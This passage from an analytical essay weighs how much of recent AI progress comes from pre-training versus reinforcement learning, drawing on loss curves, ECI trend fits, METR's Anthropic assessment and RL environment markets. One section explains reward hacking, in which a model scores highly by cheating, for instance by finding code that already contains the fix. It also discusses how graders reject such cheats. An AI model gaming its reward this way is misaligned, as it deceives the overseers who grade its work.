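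in which the yearly gain at fixed loss is $c + d\,L$ and so varies with the quality of the base. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, bases with lower loss gained more from RL, which would make $d$ negative. Suppose weak bases gain 5 points a year from better post-training and strong bases gain 9. Ivanov's simpler equation, fitted to an even mixture of the two, would give about 7. But the frontier consists of models with strong bases, so gains at fixed loss would make up 9 of its 13.3 points, or 68%. Nineteen models are too few to estimate the extra term well.

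Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and it clearly does not apply to every period. Almost all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came while pre-training loss stayed constant, whereas OpenAI's 2026 models combined new post-training with a steep fall in loss.

### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

To measure how steep that fall was, Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Cunningham at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR puts the factor between about 4 and 10. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased November model. Including it would have made the second line steeper.

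When loss falls by 0.022 a year, the probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2% a year on geometric average, compared with about 17% when loss falls by 0.156. Loss falls as much in nine months at the new rate as it would in more than five years at the old one.

ECI scores did not rise faster to match, which affects how an analyst converts loss into ability. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI was 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 AECI points a year from pre-training alone. But Epoch AI's frontier trend is 16.6 ECI points a year from all causes, and Anthropic's AECI rose by about 26 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the unreleased November model. The ratio from 2025 therefore cannot hold in 2026.

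A given fall in loss may now bring less ability, post-training may have contributed less while pre-training contributed more, or the ECI may not capture some of the improvement. The opposite mismatch occurred earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling of ECI growth to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one explanation proposed by METR researchers. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which may be why the loss data break from their trend while the ECI and a second capability measure, the MCI, do not. Loss measures prediction one token at a time, but benchmark scores for reasoning models depend on long answers. A base model could therefore become much better at prediction without an equal gain in what the finished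 model achieves by thinking longer. METR calls this a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

### Delayed improvements or a lasting change

People also disagree about why the loss fell so quickly. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) thinks that ordinary improvements accumulated and then arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied the accumulated research, and then used spare computing capacity for a few larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three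 to four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this account, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

The losses partly support this explanation. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so part of the fall after February 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had reached a year earlier with a larger, more expensive network. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or about 0.066 a year, which is three times the old rate instead of seven. Measured from GPT-4, it fell by about 0.04 a year, less than twice the old rate.

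Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Its models' loss fell by 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The recent rate is about 1.6 times the early one, a far smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. A general breakthrough in pre-training would probably have shown up at both companies, whereas a backlog at OpenAI need not have affected Anthropic. But this comparison relies on a few models measured on unknown text, so it is not conclusive.

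Another possible explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up pre-training research. According to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's post, a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could come "as soon as 2027", so the 2026 fall in loss may have a more ordinary cause. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

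If OpenAI released two years of delayed improvements in one year, pre-training's share of progress will be unusually high in 2026 and unusually low in the years before. An estimate that covers the whole period since GPT-4 is then a better guide to pre-training's future share than one that covers only 2026.

### Objections to loss as a measure

OpenAI measured loss on its own program code. Ord objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at other things. But OpenAI had a good reason to use its own code. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, members of that model's team call the internal codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public. They joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

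Ivanov tested the objection by measuring loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, and the 52% hardly changed. Code is therefore a reasonable stand-in for text in general when comparing open-weight models. But OpenAI could still have added much more code to its training data around February 2026, which would exaggerate the break.

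Tokenizers raise a different problem, because loss is an average per token and tokens vary in length. Take a text of 1,000 bytes, and a model that needs 225 units of negative log probability for the whole of it. If its tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.9. If another tokenizer splits it into 200, the loss is 1.125, although the prediction of the whole text is exactly as good. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference:

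$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Both tokenizers then give 0.325. Greene's measurements are in this unit, and Ivanov also adjusted for tokenizers.

It is unclear whether OpenAI made this adjustment when it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not, and if the newer tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss would be 0.859 in GPT-4's units, not 0.904. The loss would then have improved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, even though it appears not to have changed. This objection is much weaker for 2026 because OpenAI has mostly kept the newer tokenizer since GPT-4o.

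The held-out text is also small, as OpenAI admits. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. Random error is unlikely to produce the break, because all the models predict the same text, so a hard file is hard for all of them. If the difference between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, then with 100,000 independent tokens the standard error of the average difference is $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 0.003. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.115. Small differences, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, are less reliable measures of improvement. A small sample can also be unrepresentative, in which case all the losses would share the bias.

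A harder objection is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. It must be above zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several sensible names a programmer chose for a variable. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143, which is 35% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50 and 56% if it is 0.65. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very unequal improvements, and a straight-line equation like Ivanov's could fail close to the floor. Comparing models at equal loss on the same text avoids this problem, because both are the same distance from the floor. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, so he evidently thinks the floor is below that range.

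Finally, a developer can make loss look worse without making the finished model worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives more practical examples. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pre-training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would barely hurt the developer's business, whereas lowering a score like the ECI would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

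This is mainly a problem for future figures, because OpenAI had no limit on loss to evade when it trained the models in its series. But a change to the end of pre-training can affect loss even when no one intends to mislead, so part of the difference in loss between two generations may reflect training choices that had no effect on the finished models.

### Pachocki and Kaplan on what loss leaves out

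Pachocki sees most methods other than pre-training as ways of harnessing the intelligence it creates. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports two of Pachocki's reasons for relying on loss. The first is that benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness as models improve, while loss has stayed informative. The second is that new abilities have appeared at particular levels of loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning became productive at about 0.91, GPT-4's level. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results.

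Kaplan objects that loss misses what RL adds, and his main evidence is the large gain from GPT-4o to o3 at almost constant loss.

Both can be right, because they compare finished models with different alternatives. OpenAI had a base model at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and released its first reasoning model 18 months later. Over that time the pre-training loss barely moved and the later training changed, so compared with GPT-4o, the gain came from reasoning training. But if long chains of thought don't help a base model at GPT-3.5's level, the same reasoning training would have achieved much less two years earlier. In that case the gain also depended on the better base model, and part of it comes from the interaction between the base model and the reasoning training.

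The loss levels Pachocki names are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI identified them after the abilities had appeared, and Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The model that produced new mathematics at a loss of 0.76 had also been through OpenAI's most recent post-training, so its success does not show that the lower loss was responsible. No public experiment has separated the two, but OpenAI could do so by giving GPT-4o's old base the same post-training as GPT-6.2 Astra. If the resulting model were much worse than Astra at mathematics, that would give Pachocki's account considerable support.

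How much a limit on pre-training loss would achieve depends on who is right. If Ivanov's estimate also holds for closed frontier models, progress under a limit would continue at 35% to 75% of its present speed. But that range describes companies that were free to improve their base models. Kaplan expects that developers under a limit would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper base models, and might move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. In that case, the published loss would not reflect all of a model's next-token training, so some gains at constant loss could come from next-token prediction.

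## Reading speed-ups in the capability trend

Anyone can plot the scores of released models against time, even without access to pre-training losses. If progress suddenly sped up, an analyst can look for a change in training that happened just before. Companies began using RL on a large scale in 2024, so a speed-up at that point would be evidence that RL contributed. This argument depends on dating the speed-up accurately, and it is weaker if other things changed at the same time.

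### Fitting a line with two slopes

Epoch AI applied this method to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the models that set a new record on the ECI when they came out, which left 17, and fitted a line with one bend:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + b\,t + d\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

- $t$ is the release date in years, and $\tau$ is the date of the break.
- $a$ is a constant.
- $b$ is the yearly gain before the break.
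- $b + d$ is the yearly gain after it.

Once $\tau$ is fixed, ordinary least squares gives the other three parameters. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for $\tau$ and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. Scores rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more parameters. Epoch AI compared the lines on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, the AIC and the BIC, and the bent line scored moderately better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times and refitted both lines, the bent line scored better on the AIC 90% of the time and on the BIC about 80% of the time.

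The same kind of resampling gives 90% intervals for the results.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The data show fairly clearly that progress sped up, but not when it did. With the break fixed at 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line still explains 96.0% of the variation, down from 96.5%.

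With 17 points, a single entry can also move the best break date. Epoch AI's data listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 release date. Its later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the fit probably included a September score four months early. Removing that entry moves the break date about a month later.

### A break before the first reasoning model

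Taken at face value, a break in April 2024 counts against the RL explanation, because the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were released five months later. Even the latest date in the interval falls three weeks before their release.

However, the fitted line may not jump, and this can put the bend too early. The rates of 14 and 6 points a year given earlier come from a later analysis, in which Epoch AI fitted two separate lines to record-setting models: 13 with reasoning, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and ten without, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line stands at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. Extended backwards, the two lines meet

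$$\frac{4.7}{14.2-6.4} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

earlier, in February 2024. A line that has to be continuous must start its steeper climb before the jump in order to reach the later points. It could therefore bend in spring 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

Scores for models without reasoning suggest that the pace of progress did change earlier. The highest score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, and competitors may have spent most of the first year catching up. The second year's gain could have come from better data, better ordinary post-training and, in GPT-4.5's case, a larger network.

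This weakens the usual interpretation of the gap between 14 and 6 points a year. If models without reasoning had kept improving by 11 points a year, reasoning models would have improved only about 3 points a year faster after their initial jump. Epoch AI also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points include any gains from better base models since then.

METR's time horizons give another date for a speed-up. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about five minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for o3, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the logarithm of these lengths and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, one month after the first reasoning models came out.

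That date fits the RL explanation much better, but individual horizon estimates are very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about 20 hours. One suggestion in the discussion around the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* is to place the break around mid-2024, because the RL algorithm GRPO appeared that year. This is consistent with the data, but an analyst who picks the date to match a suspected cause can't then use the match as evidence for that cause.

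### Which abilities sped up

A better test of the RL explanation is to compare the abilities RL targets with other abilities. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added the next result and repeated both steps.

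On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line with no speed-up predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent RL has not focused on.

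RL on checkable mathematics and programming tasks should produce this pattern. The evidence would be stronger if WeirdML had more than about a year of results from before reasoning models, since a break in the trend is hard to detect from a short baseline. The effects of RL also can't be separated here from those of longer thinking, because both arrived in the same few months.

Smoothly accelerating curves fit some of the measures nearly as well. If progress followed one of those curves, there would be no particular date of a speed-up to explain. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, another LessWrong post, estimates that RL and reasoning models probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the earlier trend, without a massive break.

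### One speed-up for each company

The record belongs to whichever company is ahead, so the overall trend can steepen without any company speeding up. Suppose company A starts at 126 and gains a steady 6 points a year, while company B starts at 118 and gains a steady 14. After one year both are at 132, and the record then rises 14 points a year instead of 6.

In November 2026, nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, about a year apart. If AI assistance had caused a second general acceleration, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from large-scale RL for reasoning, adopted later than at OpenAI.

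Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table uses pairs of models near the front of each company's range.

| Company | Models compared | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o3-pro | May 2024 to June 2025 | 17 |
| OpenAI | o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | June 2025 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 | September 2025 to May 2026 | 16 |
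| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's pace was steady after 2024, as nostalgebraist's account requires. Anthropic's later pace is 1.7 times its earlier pace if the series ends with Fable 5, but less than 1.3 times if it ends with Opus 4.8, which was released 12 days earlier.

The timing is also a problem for this account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 ECI points more than the model released four months earlier. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only about 5 points. Anthropic was therefore already using RL for reasoning before its progress sped up. nostalgebraist could still be right if Anthropic greatly expanded that training in late 2025, much as OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3. Anthropic has not published figures that would show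 whether it did.

A larger base model could also explain a speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that leaked information placed the model in a new tier, larger than Opus. If Anthropic used more compute on it than the trend would predict, progress may return to a slower pace after this jump in scores. Likewise, the 2026 break in OpenAI's pre-training loss may come from a backlog of ordinary improvements, as gw argues.

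### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes measures of pre-training and RL, the training compute used in each, and scores of unreleased models.

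Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, since October 2025, Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. The AECI alone gives a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI assistance with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

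Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative, does not explain the change. This is evidence against Anthropic having used more compute than usual on Mythos, but Anthropic could still have moved compute from pre-training to RL without changing the total.

The public evidence for the size of the speed-up depends on METR's choices of analysis, which give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic has also changed the tests behind the AECI over time, which could by itself alter the slope.

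This result also depends on only a few models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. On that reading, part of the gain comes from a larger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's figure of 1.9.

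Most of the evidence for the 80% is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for believing that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

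Cotra does offer a way to judge whether the claim is plausible. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so doubling overall progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If progress in methods depends equally on researchers' work and on compute for experiments, it grows with the square root of each:

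$$\text{speed-up in methods} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up in researchers' work}}$$

AI would then have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times for late 2026, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

By the same calculation, AI assistance is unlikely to have started the break. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The gain in late 2025 would have been smaller still. After the first Mythos results, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large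 acceleration. An early boost from RL or a larger model, with AI assistance taking over later, fits these dates better than AI assistance alone.

METR's 80% concerns why Anthropic's researchers made progress faster, not how much of that progress came from pre-training or RL. AI assistants can write RL environments, improve pre-training data or find faster training methods, so even if the 80% is exactly right, all of the extra progress could still have come through RL.

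### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations for Anthropic's faster pace predict different things.

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Large-scale RL arrived late | RL compute rose steeply just before the break, and gains were largest on tasks with checkable answers |
| A larger base model | Scores jumped with the first larger model, then returned to their earlier pace |
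| AI assistance with research | Other companies that use AI as heavily also sped up, and the pace keeps rising as assistants improve |

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) applies the last of these tests to OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers used roughly ten times as many tokens in November 2026 as in July, and each contributor changed about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because similar use of AI should have produced a similar acceleration at OpenAI. More code without more experiments suggests that something else, perhaps compute, was holding research back. But the OpenAI scores in the table above end in April 2026, before most of the increase in AI use, so they can't yet show whether that increase sped up progress.

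AI assistance is easier to rule out for the speed-up of 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst doubts that AI sped up any researcher before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out about 18 months after Epoch AI's break date. Popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. If so, progress should slow once RL has no room left to grow, whereas AI assistance should keep speeding it up. Scores from 2027 could distinguish the two explanations, provided that the trend in total compute does not also change.

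Anthropic could settle more of this now. A dated record of its RL compute would show whether RL training expanded before the break, and scores for its older base models with newer RL would show how much difference the expansion made. METR saw RL and compute figures like those in such a record, but outsiders have only the trend in scores.

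## When data, environments and training methods change together

Even a full record of a company's RL compute would not show how much pre-training and RL each contributed. Developers now use the output of RL to train the next base model, so some of the improvement that seems to come from pre-training comes from earlier RL. Within RL, a new model usually gets more tasks, better grading, a different algorithm and more compute at the same time.

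### How one stage ends up inside another

Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* describes a shift towards training on text written by models, at a scale of nearly a trillion tokens. It concludes that pre-training, mid-training and post-training are no longer clearly separate.

The simplest way for RL's effects to enter pre-training is through reasoning data added near the end of it. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that runs an open collection of RL environments, described this practice in an August 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025). He said teams generate worked reasoning with models such as R1 and feed it into late-stage training. A base model trained this way has already learned some of what RL taught R1, so a comparison that starts from this base attributes that ability to pre-training.

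The timing of such data matters as well as the amount. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests a finished model on the text used at each point in its training to find which it retained best. In one run with a 610-million-parameter model, high-quality text helped most when placed at the point of best retention, which came before the end of training. Two base models trained on the same text in a different order can therefore differ in ability.

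Developers also train new base models on attempts that earlier models wrote during RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a Meta coding model whose mid-training used a trillion tokens, including attempts that a previous version had produced in RL environments. The benefit of mid-training persisted after later fine-tuning. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI also collects data from its RL programmes and uses it in mid-training.

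Suppose a base model scores 40 and RL raises its score to 60. The developer adds successful attempts from that RL run to the next base model's training data, and the new model scores 55 before RL and 70 after it. The base has improved by 15 points, while RL's contribution appears to have fallen from 20 points to 15. But if the new base would have scored only 43 without those attempts, 12 of its 15 extra points came from the earlier RL.

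Model-written text can affect pre-training loss too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study of more than 1,000 models, found that at larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text could reach the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text. But a model that can follow an instruction to rephrase a page has normally had post-training, so some of a fall in pre-training loss may depend on the post-training of another model.

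Distillation is the third route. With MiMo-V2-Flash, the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced a way to merge specialist models into one, in which a student model writes its own attempts and the specialists act as its teachers. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use this method. In a common form of it, the feedback on each token $y_t$ is

$$a_t=\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

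where both probabilities depend on the tokens before $y_t$. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the feedback is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the feedback is −1.39.

The student gets a signal on every token, so it can acquire an ability with much less compute than the teacher needed. The student's own training compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher's RL or for any better pre-training the teacher had, as with the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions.

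The last route runs the other way, with next-token training taking place during RL. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT in 2022, because RL on human preferences had made the model worse at some ordinary language tasks. Leaving out a term that kept the model close to its starting point, the training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pre-training text}}[\ln p(x)]$$

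The second term is the pre-training objective, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Song and colleagues' small puzzle-solving model also kept learning from worked solutions during RL. Leading developers publish little about how much they currently do this. Any improvement from the second term comes after the base model is trained, so a same-base comparison would count it as a gain from RL.

### What changes inside RL

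Even a developer that kept its training stages separate would have trouble explaining a gain from RL. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, and the respondents' most consistent concern was robustness against reward hacking. A model hacks the reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

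Better graders can change what a model learns from the same tasks. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 5% of its attempts and is rewarded for cheating in another 10%. Two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are cheats, so RL makes cheating more likely. If a new grader rejects 90% of those cheats, five-sixths of the rewarded attempts are honest, and RL mostly teaches the intended skill with the same tasks and number of attempts.

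How useful a task is for training also depends on the base model. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least around 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Raising a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 5% raises its chance of solving the task at least once in 64 attempts from 47% to 96%. A better base model can therefore make hard tasks useful for training without any change to the tasks.

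Changes to the algorithm and the training system are hard to separate from changes in compute. In RL, some attempts at a task take far longer than others, and chips sit idle while they finish. Kourabi and Patel describe a method that updates the model's weights while the slow attempts are still running, which can double the number of training steps in a given time. RL compute may also go to grading and monitoring. Lambert notes that RL environments rely heavily on language models as graders where no automatic check exists, and that OpenAI estimated that monitoring chains of thought takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a company doubles its RL compute but also adds model graders and monitoring, the amount of practice the model gets may grow by much less than a factor of two.

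### The supply and price of environments

The market for environments grew quickly in 2025. In September, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, according to a report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent on.

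| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| An exceptionally complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| Compute spent on one task during RL | About $2,400 |

A company that spent $1 billion entirely on tasks, at the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 each, could buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Training on them, at $2,400 of compute each, would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. The true number of tasks would be lower, because some of the money pays for website copies and exclusive rights, which raise the price four- or fivefold. The prices come from the same two articles, and the compute figure comes from Mechanize, one of the sellers.

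Growth in the number of environments is much harder to establish. Anthropic had thousands of them by December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, but it has not published a comparable count for 2025. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, but a count of tasks can't be compared directly with a count of environments. One copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one, so "thousands of environments" could mean thousands of tasks or hundreds of thousands.

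Spending figures also don't show how much developers spend on RL. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate in Forbes that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but no one has published a separate figure for environments. Developers don't necessarily buy environments for RL, since they also use them to produce examples for fine-tuning. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how customers divide their use.

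The number of tasks is a poor measure of their quality, because software can produce tasks in bulk. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Its pipeline kept 21,336 of them, fewer than one in twenty. Each had to have a test that failed before the change and passed after it, and to meet other conditions. Other software creates tasks by adding bugs to working programs. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was keeping quality high as the number of tasks grew.

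Suppliers often sell the same environment to several developers. If the environment works well, those developers' models all improve at about the same time. In a regression such as Ivanov's, that improvement would appear as progress at fixed loss, just as an improvement from a new training algorithm would.

### Environments that resemble the test

If the tasks in a new environment resemble those in a benchmark, training on them can raise the benchmark score far more than general ability, even if the model has never seen the actual test problems. The model may learn which files to inspect first, how long to keep trying, or what form of answer the checker accepts. These are real skills, but they may help little with other work.

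Researchers measured a form of this effect in base models in 2024. Across 56 language models, they estimated that, at equal pre-training compute, those trained after November 2023 scored well above older ones on MMLU and GSM8K. The advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned every model on the same ample set of practice material for each test. The most likely explanation is that the newer models' pre-training data already included that kind of question.

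Evidence for RL in 2026 is less direct. Barber and Denain describe coding environments with tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, and Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Environments can also resemble benchmarks without anyone intending to raise scores. Kourabi and Patel report that developers hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to write tasks, and that similar experts would help build tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Barber and Denain also heard that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

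Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and the ECI's leading models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. Both findings are consistent with this, but neither proves that training aimed at benchmarks was the cause.

Agreement between capability measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. The ECI and METR's time horizons both depend heavily on tasks that a program can check, which are the easiest tasks to turn into reinforcement learning environments. Training on such tasks could make both trends steeper, even if models improved no faster than before at other work.

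Researchers could adapt the 2024 method to RL by giving an older and a newer model the same additional RL on practice tasks for one benchmark, continuing until neither improves, and then comparing their scores. If most of the newer model's lead disappears, the lead came mainly from familiarity with the kind of task. If most of the lead remains, the newer model has some other advantage, perhaps a better base model or more general skills from RL.

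### A grid of old and new training recipes

Pre-training has the same problem on a smaller scale, since developers change the network and the text together. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that separates their effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe (the network design, optimiser and training settings) and one public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

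The researchers trained every recipe on every corpus, for 49 combinations. Companies never release most of these, such as GPT-2's design with 2025 text. The researchers compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They could not use loss as the common measure because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

To express the gains as compute, the researchers trained models with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations and looked for the best network size at each budget. They found the smallest budget at which an improved combination matched the reference. If training on the old text takes $10^{19}$ operations to reach a score and training on the new text takes $8.3\times10^{17}$ to reach the same score, the gain is 12-fold. At the largest budget, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold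 gain.

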